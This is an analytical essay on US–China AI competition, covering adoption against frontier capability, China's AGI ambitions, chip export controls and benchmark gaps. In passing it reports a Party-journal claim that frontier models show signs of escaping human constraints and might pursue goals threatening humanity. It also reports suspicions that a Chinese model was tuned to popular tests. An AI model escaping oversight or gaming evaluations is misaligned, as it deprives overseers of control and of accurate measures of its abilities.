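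A breakthrough in code-breaking is also far from enough to win a war or dominate an economy. Stefan Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, a response to Amodei, asks how a marginal advantage in a frontier model becomes military domination, and why manufacturing, energy, logistics and alliances should now count for less. Reading an enemy's messages can be very valuable in a crisis, but only to a country with the ships, missiles or diplomats to act on what it learns.

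### Are better models easier to adopt?

If better models are easier to use, leading at the frontier may be a good way to spread AI. Many firms find current models awkward because they don't learn on the job. Patel argues that this limits their usefulness, and says GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. After a few months, a human editor remembers which jokes he cuts and how he likes an interview to begin.

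A model that could learn this way would need much less expert help to install. A small textile firm could show it last year's orders, correct it for a few weeks, and leave it to do the work. A shortage of the engineers Ding counts would then matter much less. Kokotajlo expects such improvements soon. He told Patel that once AI research had sped up, limitations such as current models' need for huge amounts of data would "melt away" relatively quickly.

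Kapoor and colleagues think that the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects more than the models' abilities will. They still call AI transformative, and an earlier essay by two of them, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, counted electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years because of regulation and the risk to patients. Kapoor and colleagues want governments to look for ways to speed up the testing, which depends on institutions and has little to do with which country trained the model.

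Each side is probably right about some jobs. Video editors' work is open to any model that can do it well, and people will use a better model for more of it without any change in the law. In hospitals, courts and power stations, somebody has to approve the system and take responsibility for its mistakes. A lead at the frontier therefore helps a country much more with work like video editing than with work that needs this approval.

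Ease of use may not help the leader for long. If this year's American model is easy to adopt, a Chinese model that matches it six months later should be too, and Chinese firms will lose only half a year. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available. Ease of use would favour the leader decisively only if the follower took a long time to match the leader's model, or if early users gained something that later ones couldn't, such as customers who never switched back.

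### A worked example

Some simple arithmetic shows how the length of the lag affects the argument. The numbers are illustrative and are not estimates for either country.

Suppose a country's benefit from AI equals the capability of its models multiplied by the share of tasks in which it uses them, and that capability doubles every 12 months. The leader's models have a capability of 1 and it uses them in 30% of tasks, so its benefit is 0.30. The follower uses AI in 50% of tasks, but its models are *L* months behind, so their capability is 2^(−*L*/12).

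| Follower's lag | Capability of its models | Follower's benefit | Leader's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 3 months | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| 6 months | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 8.8 months | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 12 months | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

The two countries benefit equally when the follower lags by 12 × log2(50/30) months, or about 8.8 months. The follower benefits more if the lag is shorter, because it uses its somewhat worse models more widely, and the leader benefits more if the lag is longer.

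The result is sensitive to the other numbers. At a six-month lag, the leader could catch up by raising its adoption from 30% to a little over 35%. If the leader eventually used AI in 80% of tasks and the follower in 90%, the follower would come out ahead only if it lagged by less than about two months. An advantage in adoption is worth most early on, when the gap between the two countries can still be large. That advantage shrinks as both approach 100%, whereas a lead in capability has no such ceiling.

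The model leaves out a lot. Real benefits aren't proportional to capability. A camera that already catches every cracked weld gains nothing from a much better AI model, while a small improvement could make a useless drug-research model valuable. Capability also has no natural unit, so it's unclear what doubling it would mean. The model treats all tasks as equally important, ignores the price of using AI, and assumes that each country uses only its own AI models, although Airbnb already uses Alibaba's. It also treats capability and adoption as independent, when better AI models may spread faster and wider use may produce data for improving them. Finally, it can't represent cases like the cryptography discovery, where a single user might be enough.

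### Whether the lag stays the same

The example also assumes that both countries' models improve at the same steady pace, which believers in recursive self-improvement reject. Suppose the follower starts six months behind, and AI research then doubles the leader's pace while the follower's stays the same. The follower's advantage in total benefit would disappear in slightly under three months. After a year, its benefit would be about 0.18 on a scale where the leader's is still 0.30, and it would have to use AI in about 85% of tasks to match the leader.

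Suppose instead that both countries double their pace. If the follower also matches each of the leader's advances twice as quickly as before, its lag falls from six months to three, and its benefit stays at 0.35. If it still takes six months, its benefit falls to 0.25, because the leader now makes twice as much progress in that time. So when progress speeds up, a follower can lose more from the same lag.

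A leading company can keep its best models for its own researchers for a while before selling them, which tends to widen the gap. It can also turn its lead into more compute. In August 2026 Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, told Dwarkesh Patel that about a third of the compute coming online that year was for OpenAI and Anthropic. If better models bring in more revenue and companies spend it on more compute, the gap could grow even without an automated researcher.

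A follower also has the advantage of knowing which results are possible, and it can learn from published papers and the leader's former employees and train its models on the leader's outputs. If new ideas keep getting harder to find, the leader has to do the hardest work first. Anthropic's redactions to the METR report fit either account, because they suggest both that the company's knowledge would help its rivals if it leaked and that the company can keep at least some of it secret.

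The leader might also choose to slow down. By September 2026, Amodei had concluded that AI was advancing drastically fast and that companies should improve its capabilities more slowly (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). In November, Amodei set out voluntary steps that Anthropic had taken (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026).

METR compared Anthropic's rate of progress only with the company's own past, so the doubling it found doesn't show whether Anthropic's lead is growing. Chinese companies may have sped up less, by the same amount or more. If China stays about six months behind, as Schmidt estimated in October 2026, and progress doesn't speed up much, a follower that uses AI more widely could benefit more than the leader for years. If the leader's research accelerates and the follower's doesn't, wider adoption would make up the difference for only a few months. Counting the months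 between each leading American model and the first Chinese model to match it, over several generations, would provide better evidence.

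## The view that China is pursuing AGI as well as applications

Schmidt and Xu thought China was much less concerned than Silicon Valley with surpassing human intelligence. Many Americans who expect recursive self-improvement agree, and conclude that China is preparing for the wrong contest. Other analysts think both groups are wrong about China, and that it is trying to build AGI while also spreading the AI it already has.

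In its reply to Schmidt and Shanahan, CSET wrote that China "has by no means de-emphasized its state-sponsored pursuit of AGI". Chinese researchers are working on several routes to AGI at once. Some build language models like DeepSeek's, while others work on AI modelled on the brain, on hybrid systems that use brain-computer interfaces, and on *embodied AI*, which acts and learns in the physical world through robots, vehicles or other machines. Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, has asked whether the talk of applications hides an AGI effort.

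Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke disagreed in a 2025 essay for The Wire China, writing that most of China's influential policy advisers did not expect AGI soon and saw current models as a promising but probably inadequate step towards it. They added that China's top leaders had not made AGI a national target, and that it was unclear whether they wanted it. ChinaTalk reached a similar conclusion after staging a debate between an imaginary believer and an imaginary sceptic, using evidence from early 2025. It judged that the sceptic had the stronger case, especially about government policy.

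Qian takes a position between these two, calling Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". ChinaTalk uses "AGI-pilled" for people who think AI will probably surpass humans at nearly all mental work within years, not decades, and that this justifies very large investments. A government that is only curious might fund some research and wait to see the results.

The disagreement is partly about the word "race". Governments have funded nuclear fusion research for decades without racing to finish it, and China could treat AGI the same way. CSET could then be right that China is pursuing AGI even if the Wire China article is right that it isn't racing. They would still disagree about how much the state cares about this research, and the official documents are hard to interpret on that point because they use an ambiguous Chinese term.

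### What 通用人工智能 means

The Chinese term for AGI is 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*). Its first two characters mean "general" or "general-purpose", so the term can describe a machine with human-level abilities or just a model that can do many different tasks, as ChatGPT could in 2023.

William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of CSET think analysts make too much of this. They told Mercy Kuo of The Diplomat that Pei Wang, a colleague of the researcher who popularised the term "AGI", proposed the Chinese term for the same concept. Their team has studied thousands of Chinese documents on AI and finds that writers use the two terms interchangeably, often putting "AGI" in parentheses after the Chinese term.

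That is good evidence of what the term usually means to scientists, but officials and scholars don't always use it that way. In a Chinese journal of international politics in 2025, Su Ruolin and Jia Kai refer to 通用人工智能 "represented by" large language models, which already existed. A draft paper by a Tsinghua University institute and Alibaba instead uses the term as another name for "strong AI", and suggests that language models may be leading towards it. The city of Beijing has measures to promote 通用人工智能, but High Capacity, a newsletter on Chinese technology, found that they hardly differ from ordinary AI policy. They cover computing power, data, models and applications, and don't mention a radical change in society.

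The Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making group, used the term "AGI" in the spring of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out. ChinaTalk's believer took this as a sign of serious long-term ambition. The sceptic replied that party newspapers often explain such announcements afterwards, as a People's Daily article did a couple of months later. The sceptic's reading seems better in this case, because the article contrasted general-purpose AI with AI built for a single task and did not discuss machines that could outthink people.

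The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 is stronger evidence that China is pursuing AGI. In it, the government promised to "explore pathways toward the development of" 通用人工智能, a term that can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. The next sentence of the plan calls for work on general-purpose large models (通用大模型) alongside models for particular industries. Qian argues that the drafters would not have listed 通用人工智能 and general-purpose large models separately if they had meant the same thing. She accepts that it was safe to read the term as general-purpose AI when Beijing used it in 2017, but she no longer thinks it is.

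The word "explore" also supports her reading. By 2026, hundreds of millions of people in China were using general-purpose models, so the government had no need to look for a path to them. The verb also shows how limited the commitment was, because officials can explore something without a budget, a deadline or anyone being responsible for the result. Qian notes that AGI does not appear in the plan's executive summary. Still, if Sheehan is right about how Chinese officials respond to central documents, even a weak verb could help a laboratory director get AGI research approved.

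Even someone who uses the term in its stronger sense may mean something modest. Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, discussed the subject with a commentator in People's Daily in January 2026. In the English version, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), he describes AGI as an "information processing tool" that approaches or reaches human intelligence. He says superintelligence would be something like a living being that surpasses people in every way and might be impossible to control. An official who shared these definitions could want AGI for the economy but fear what Altman or Amodei would expect to follow it.

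### How a robot could lead to AGI

Many American AI companies hope to reach AGI mainly by automating coding and the research that improves their models. Several Chinese scientists and executives describe a longer route, in which AI also learns by acting in the physical world. Qian quotes Zhang Peng, the head of Zhipu, a Beijing company also known as Z.ai. Zhang would first build a brain, then give it hands and feet, and then use the results of its actions to improve the brain.

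Developers teaching a robot to carry tea in a care home might start with a *multimodal* model, which can handle images and sound as well as text, so that the robot can recognise a cup and understand a request. They would add a *world model*, which predicts how the robot's actions will change its surroundings. A chatbot works through a problem by producing more text, whereas a robot with a world model can compare the likely results of several movements before choosing one.

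The robot then picks up the cup and may spill the tea. Its cameras and sensors record the result, the developers retrain the model on that data, and the robot tries again with the updated model. Supporters of this approach expect that enough repetitions, across enough robots and tasks, will give the model abilities it could not learn from any amount of text.

Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, argues that a fixed collection of data, however large, contains only what people have already expressed. He thinks AI that works in more and more physical settings will eventually be able to improve its own data, training systems and design. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, who began studying embodied AI in the 1980s, describes three stages in which language models interact with people, then AI agents interact with virtual worlds, and finally embodied AI interacts with the physical world. Andrew Yao, who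 won the Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, considers embodied AI crucial but expects large models to remain the foundation.

Chinese researchers have not agreed on a single route to AGI. DeepSeek, for example, shows no clear interest in robots. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the company had bet on three routes: mathematics and code, multimodal models, and natural language. CSET's *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* describes this variety as an advantage, because a country that backs several methods is better protected if one stops working.

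The embodied route matters to the argument over China's aims because money for applications can fund much of it. A mayor may fund a robot training site because the city has too few young people to care for its old people. The same site gives a scientist who wants AGI thousands of recordings of robots succeeding and failing at physical tasks. The AI+ Opinions don't need to mention AGI for laboratories to use them to support work on it. Qian reports that state-backed laboratories already interpret the AI+ initiative creatively to justify research aimed at AGI, including work on agents and AI for science.

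It is much less certain that the route will work. A robot can practise pouring tea a million times in an afternoon only in simulation, and the data from a robot that folds towels is mostly about folding towels. Nobody has shown that such data would help an AI draft a contract or design a chip. The route also suits a country with many factories and limited access to advanced chips, so some supporters may believe in it partly because it is the one open to them.

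The overlap in funding also makes China's intentions harder to judge. A government that pays for 10,000 robots might want AGI, cheaper cars or both. Chinese scientists see no contradiction between practical AI and AGI, as CSET says, but the officials who pay them may not have AGI in mind.

### Who in China wants AGI

In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Qian recommends asking what someone means by "AGI" and by "China" before asking whether China takes AGI seriously. Her example is a Chinese online guide called "Way to AGI", which had attracted over 2 million visitors. Of the 129 foreign information sources it recommended, only three focused explicitly on AGI. Much of the guide was about how to make money from chatbots and other AI products.

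The evidence about top party leaders mostly supports the sceptics. In July 2026 Xi Jinping gave the main speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. According to a commentary by the state news agency Xinhua, he wanted AI to serve "thousands of industries" and to become humanity's trusted tool. The commentary does not mention AGI. Ding Xuexiang, the vice-premier in charge of the Party's science and technology commission, had earlier said that China would not "blindly follow trends or engage in unrestrained international competition". ChinaTalk's believer dismissed such statements as diplomacy, meant to avoid alarming Washington.

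Some people who believe in AGI do have access to the leadership. In April 2025 Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed the Politburo on AI at a meeting chaired by Xi. According to Qian, Zheng thinks AGI must not only process data but also sense its surroundings, act and adjust to what happens, including among people. Qian also finds that the technologies listed in the Five-Year Plan closely match those Chinese AI scientists had been recommending. This suggests that the scientists influenced the text, but not that they persuaded Xi that AGI was close.

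Liang Wenfeng met both Xi and Premier Li Qiang after DeepSeek's success in early 2025. ChinaTalk's sceptic pointed out that hardware companies such as Huawei and BYD had the most prestigious seats at the meeting with Xi. In its annual work report, the government then promised wider use of large models and AI-enabled phones but did not mention AGI. If Liang went to ask for a national AGI project, he does not seem to have got one.

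Chinese ministries have talked about AGI more than they have funded it. The industry ministry, MIIT, named AGI (通用人工智能) as a priority in a funding round, alongside humanoid robots, brain-computer interfaces and the metaverse. The target for the projects was data centres with 1,024 graphics processors by 2025, while American companies were building clusters of about 100,000. Beijing, Anhui and Guangdong also announced programmes to share computing power and data for large models. Their documents mention brain-inspired AI and other new approaches, but the applications they emphasise are healthcare, government services, city management and self-driving cars.

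CSET's case is strongest for the state laboratories. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence predicted that world models would become the main route to AGI in 2026. Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, puts embodied AI at the last stage of AGI development. Zhu Song-chun leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which is trying to build AI that acquires values from human examples. In remarks published in Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*, Zhu rejects the idea that America pursues ambitious goals while China just applies AI. He says most people at companies who talk about AGI haven't researched it deeply and use the term to raise money.

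Zhu has a point about the incentives. Zhang Peng described his loop shortly before Zhipu sold shares to the public, and a company that promises AGI can expect more attention than one that promises better invoice software. Qian acknowledges this but thinks too many founders, professors and state scientists describe similar designs for it all to be marketing. The researchers could also have copied the idea from one another, but their descriptions would still be evidence of what they are trying to build.

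Company leaders have been the most explicit. Liang said "Our destination is AGI". In early 2025 Wu called AGI Alibaba's ultimate goal and defined it as AI that could perform more than 80% of human capabilities. His reason was that wages make up about half of the world's economic output, so AI that could do most of that work would create the world's largest industry. By October 2025 Alibaba was also talking about superintelligence, and CSET's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025) notes that this challenged the common view of China as interested only in practical uses. Robin Li, the head of Baidu, was more doubtful and said that nobody knew how to reach that level of intelligence.

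A lack of funding used to be one of the best arguments against the view that China is pursuing AGI. In early 2025 no major Chinese AI start-up was worth more than $3.3 billion, apart possibly from DeepSeek, which had no outside investors. Peng (2026) reported in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* that by October 2026 DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion with Tencent's backing. Investors now plainly take seriously a company whose stated goal is AGI. But this is mostly evidence about the private sector, and a state AGI programme would presumably not need Tencent's money.

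### Chinese companies on self-improvement

Qian's two main examples of AI self-improvement work that is not labelled as such are the Shanghai Innovation Institute and MiniMax. The state-backed institute said its system had discovered more than 100 new model designs in two days, but described the work in terms of agents and the government's targets for AI use. MiniMax, which other Chinese companies saw as purely commercial, said AI was writing 80% of its new code.

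By the autumn of 2026, Chinese researchers were talking more openly about self-improvement. *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reports that Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, called recursive self-improvement a critical pathway to AGI. Tang thought it could transform research but would also create new risks for human oversight. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence.

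These statements weaken the contrast between an American software route and a Chinese robot route, since Zhipu appears to want both. The statements don't show how fast Zhipu's research is progressing, and measuring that would take something like METR's study of Anthropic. A company can share Anthropic's ambition but lack the chips to pursue it at the same scale.

Analysts who only search speeches for "AGI" will miss unlabelled work, as Qian warned. They could also mistake other work for AGI research, now that the label is fashionable. The share of research tasks that AI completes without help would be better evidence than whether the word appears.

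### An "intelligence explosion" in a Party journal

On 16 November 2026, the website of *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an article on the difficulties of governing AI internationally. Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals at odds with what people expected and might even threaten human survival.

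The Chinese for "intelligence explosion" here is 智能爆发. According to jacquesthibs, some Chinese readers read it more loosely as "intelligence burst", which could mean little more than rapid progress. The rest of the sentence suggests the stronger meaning, since ordinary progress in chatbots would not obviously threaten human survival. Elsewhere in the article, Qing Yuan wrote that advanced agents had begun to show signs of continuous self-evolution and that the usual tests could not predict the limits of their abilities.

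Analysts disagree about how much authority the article has. jacquesthibs reports that Sheehan called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, but others may read it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Qing Yuan's byline gives no office or institution. The article quotes Xi at length on global governance, but the passage on human survival is not one of the quotations, and Xinhua's account of the speech contains nothing like it. On 27 November Qiushi's website repeated the passage in a column of its own. The editors evidently did not regret publishing it, but the repetition doesn't show that anyone more senior had endorsed it.

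In the article, Qing Yuan proposes laws, monitoring, early warnings and emergency responses to keep AI under human control. Qing does not ask anyone to slow down and wants to leave industry reasonable room to experiment. The article also criticises "certain countries" for export controls and suggests that governments begin by cooperating on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief. A companion column repeated these recommendations.

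Two months earlier, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, had written about AI's dangers in the journal of the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator. *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026) points out that he did not mention human extinction. He listed six major risks, starting with the threat to the country's political system and ideology from people who use AI to spread rumours cheaply and in bulk. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that he also named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking ability. Chen did not accuse anyone of using them against China.

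Chen also supported faster development. In Cowhig's translation in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026), he summarises Xi's policy as mobilising resources nationwide, relying on China's own technology and taking an "application-oriented approach", with security as the minimum requirement. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reported that he called for a national system to prevent and control AI's risks. Around the same time, Beijing rejected American calls to slow development, according to Rao's *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (2026).

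Chen's essay is better evidence of the government's priorities, because he runs a ministry and signed it in that role. It shows that at least one senior official was worried about American frontier models and saw AI as an area of great-power rivalry. He could hold both views without expecting AGI, since a government that fears Mythos has good reason to want a comparable model even if its leaders don't take the idea of an intelligence explosion seriously.

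The Qiushi article is more useful as evidence that the idea of an intelligence explosion is now acceptable in official discussion. ChinaTalk's believer argued that people who worry about existential risk must believe in very powerful AI. That seems right about Qing Yuan, whose identity is unclear. But a leader who shared that belief could respond by racing, seeking an agreement with Washington, or doing some of each.

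### What a state AGI programme would look like

ChinaTalk suggested that a sign of real change would be the government or major investors centralising resources on a radical scale while changing what they said in public. For a state programme, the clearest signs would be a senior official in charge, a budget for AGI rather than AI in general, and an order to pool chips and researchers from rival companies. China did something similar under its "two bombs, one satellite" programme, which concentrated scientists and money on nuclear weapons, missiles and space. Xi has praised that kind of mobilisation in general terms, but ChinaTalk found no sign that he had applied it to AGI.

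The large sums the state has announced don't fit this description well. In January 2025 the Bank of China promised 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) over five years to support AI. The money was meant for chips, data and computing centres, but also for robotics, new materials, biomanufacturing and the "low-altitude economy" of drones and small aircraft. ChinaTalk's sceptic also doubted that cautious state banks would put much of it into speculative research. China's AI chips were also scattered among many small clusters, some of which stood idle.

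Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found no large investment in a Manhattan Project for AGI either. Qian, writing after the Five-Year Plan came out, described the pursuit of AGI as a movement from below that was gradually gaining influence at the top. CSET has shown that the state funds AGI research through several routes, but not that it has a single programme with a deadline. Hannas and Chang may think that distinction matters less than the shared goal, but it matters a great deal for predicting how quickly China could reach AGI.

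In July 2026, Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to China's best open models, according to Popa (2026), in *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*. The founder, Tang Jie, argued against such limits, saying that security comes from openness. Limits would suggest that officials see strategic value in frontier models, though officials could also want to protect Chinese companies' profits or stop foreigners from misusing the models.

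None of this rules out the secret effort that Gewirtz asked about, since public documents are unlikely to reveal one. But talking about applications would be an odd way to hide it when Liang, Wu and Tang discuss AGI openly, the government has included AGI in the Five-Year Plan, and a Party journal has published a warning about an intelligence explosion. A secret programme would still need large amounts of electricity, tens of thousands of advanced chips and many of the country's best researchers. Foreign intelligence services would do better to look for signs of these, such as a new computing cluster with no known customer or well-known researchers who suddenly stopped publishing.

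## Whether China's emphasis is a choice or a result of scarce chips

China may emphasise applications because its leaders expect the biggest benefits there, or because its companies can't get enough advanced chips to lead at the frontier. If scarcity is the reason, the strategy could change soon after a trade deal or better Chinese factories provide more chips. A strategy chosen for its expected benefits would probably outlast the shortage.

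The answer also affects how much export controls can achieve. They can hold back a country that wants to reach the frontier but lacks the chips. If Beijing mainly wants to use AI in hospitals and steelworks, the controls achieve less and still cost American chipmakers sales.

### The shortage of compute

The United States has expanded its controls on advanced chips "in fits and starts" since October 2022, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Brookings concludes that these controls, together with smaller budgets, make it nearly impossible for Chinese companies to match American ones on compute alone.

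America is spending far more on AI than China. Brookings cites a projection that American spending on AI computing infrastructure will pass $2.8 trillion by 2029. The Chinese figures are less complete. The Bank of China's 1 trillion yuan is about $28 billion a year, but not all of it is for computing, and it excludes spending by companies such as Alibaba. The $12 billion or more that DeepSeek was raising in October 2026 is about 2% of the $650 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend that year.

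A comparison of individual models gets closer to what the shortage means in practice. Epoch AI estimates how many floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) developers used to train each model, and combines many tests into one capability score. These are some of its figures for 2025:

| Model | Country | Released | Training compute (operations) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
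| Grok 3 | United States | February | 3.5 × 10^26 | 138.7 |
| Grok 4 | United States | July | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | United States | August | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | China | September | 1.5 × 10^25 | 145.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | November | 4.2 × 10^24 | 145.1 |

Epoch AI marks the compute figures for Grok 4, GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max as speculative, but the differences are too big for estimation error alone to explain. GPT-5 used about 16 times as much compute as Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, and Grok 4 about 120 times as much, yet their scores are much closer together. Kimi K2 Thinking also beat Grok 3, which came out nine months earlier and used about 80 times as much compute. Moonshot found ways to get better performance from less compute, although some of these may have involved learning from American models.

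What Chinese companies do with more chips is better evidence of what they want. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. It was by far the largest open-weight model, almost twice the size of DeepSeek V4, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Nvidia chips outside China were crucial to its development, according to a report by The Information cited in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (KIberblick, 2026). A company that preferred small, cheap models would not have rented chips abroad to build one this big.

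### The rule on renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't import Nvidia's best chips could rent time on them in a third country. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) announced a rule intended to stop companies from getting around the export controls this way. It took effect on 19 November.

Under the new rule, anyone who supplies advanced American chips to a data centre needs a licence if they know the data centre will provide "significant" compute to companies whose headquarters or parent company is in China. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, less than 1% of the size of the roughly 100,000-chip clusters that American companies were already building in early 2025. Linked data centres count as one, so operators can't avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's work between them. Data centres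 that already exceeded the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". According to Morrison Foerster, exporters now also need licences to send these chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some American-owned buyers.

Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to anonymous sources in a Reuters story carried by The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Kimi K4 would then arrive around the middle of 2027. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) says the company is trying to rent more capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Renting in Europe may not help much,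 because the rule applies worldwide.

Z.ai (Zhipu) is less exposed because part of its own data centre, which uses Chinese chips, is already running. Even so, the rule could delay its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, until early 2027 or later. These forecasts come from unnamed people, and the Moonshot forecast assumes a complete loss of access, although Washington could still grant licences. The forecasts still support the view that compute limits how often the leading Chinese companies can release a new frontier model.

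### Signs that Beijing chose applications anyway

In 2015, seven years before the chip controls, the State Council launched "Internet+", the campaign AI+ is named after. The campaign shows that Chinese governments adopt this kind of policy even when no one is restricting their access to the technology. It doesn't show that they prefer it to competing at the frontier, because in 2015 they didn't have to choose between the two.

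A policy from 2022 is more relevant to the question. On 29 July, less than three months before the American controls, six Chinese ministries and commissions completed the *Guiding Opinions on Accelerating Scenario Innovation* (Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology, 2022). The ministries listed dozens of "scenarios", or practical uses for AI, including rubber tapping, port cranes, elder care and fraud detection. They asked local governments to publish lists of problems that AI companies could solve, and wanted officials to move from giving out projects to giving out opportunities. Many of the same fields reappeared in the AI+ Opinions three years later.

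The ministries called China's data and computing resources "increasingly abundant" and counted them among its strengths. The problems they listed were a poor understanding of scenarios and too few chances for companies to try things out, not a shortage of chips. This is fairly strong evidence that the push for applications did not begin as a response to the October controls. However, the United States had already restricted Huawei's access to chips, so the ministries knew that supplies could be cut.

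The 2022 document is weaker evidence that China turned away from the frontier. It came out four months before ChatGPT, when few governments had a policy on building the largest language models. The ministries also called for faster "AI technology breakthroughs" and described practical use as a way to improve the technology. In their view, a hospital that tried out a diagnostic tool would help its developer improve it.

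The most revealing of these cases is Beijing's decision to limit imports of Nvidia's H200 chip after Washington relaxed its controls on selling it to China. Brookings explains the limits as a way to favour China's own chip industry. A government that believed AGI was two years away, and that the first country to build it would win, would presumably have let its companies buy every H200 they could get. The limits are therefore good evidence that Beijing did not believe this.

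China's limits on Nvidia imports are poor evidence that Beijing doesn't care about the frontier. When Chinese companies buy from Nvidia, Huawei loses customers and revenue it could use to improve its own chips, and Washington can stop the sales again at any time. A government that wanted the world's best AI in 2035 could sensibly accept somewhat worse models in 2026. The limits also cause part of the current chip shortage, so export controls are not the only reason for it.

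### How far behind Chinese models are

Most estimates suggest that the gap between Chinese and American models is narrowing, although they put its size anywhere from a couple of weeks to about eight months. If scarce chips had pushed Chinese companies out of frontier research, the gap should be widening.

Testers measure the gap by counting the months between a Chinese model's release and the release of the first American model to reach the same score. Epoch AI's average gap since 2023 is seven months, ranging from four to 14. That average mostly covers models older than DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3, which caused most of the argument in 2026.

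The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 that April and put it about eight months behind. CAISI assumes that a model with ability θ has a σ(θ − δ) chance of succeeding at a task of difficulty δ, where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when ability matches difficulty. It finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then scales them so that 400 extra points of ability multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 would solve half the time.

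DeepSeek's own results put V4 level with American models that were only about two months old. Its estimate differs from CAISI's because the two used different tests. V4 and GPT-5.5 both got 96% on problems from a university mathematics contest. On PortBench, a private test in which models translate programs between programming languages, V4 got 44% and GPT-5.5 got 78%. CAISI's estimate deserves more weight than DeepSeek's. CAISI works for a government with an interest in the answer, but it committed to its tests before seeing the results, and DeepSeek could not have tuned its model to a test it had never seen.

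Kimi K3 looked much closer to the frontier when it came out on 16 July. It ranked third on the general index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 tests that Moonshot published and Fable 5 on 12, according to a count by scaling01. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, titled his report on the model "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*.

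Kimi K3 did far worse at hacking. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers gave models 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best American models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company's network, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Ordinary customers would not have got the American models' results, because the testers switched off those models' safeguards, but the tests still measure what each country's developers can build.

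In *Import AI 465* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suspected that Moonshot had tuned K3 to popular tests, because he had found some brittleness in the model. Clark works for a competitor, but Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, also thought that K3 probably did better on tests than in practical use. He added that Moonshot had run every test at maximum effort, typically using many more tokens than the American models do. His median guess was that K3 was six months behind, and he thought the gap was at least four months.

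Other measures compare open-weight models with closed ones, which only roughly matches comparing China with America because some open models are American. Epoch AI finds that the best open models have been four months behind on average since January 2026. The UK institute's estimate was four to seven months, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

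Newspapers often report the gap as a percentage instead. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from 9% in May and from 10–15% over the previous year. By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3%. Such percentages are hard to interpret because an average depends heavily on how many easy tests it includes. For example, V4 and GPT-5.5 were level in the mathematics contest but 34 points apart on PortBench.

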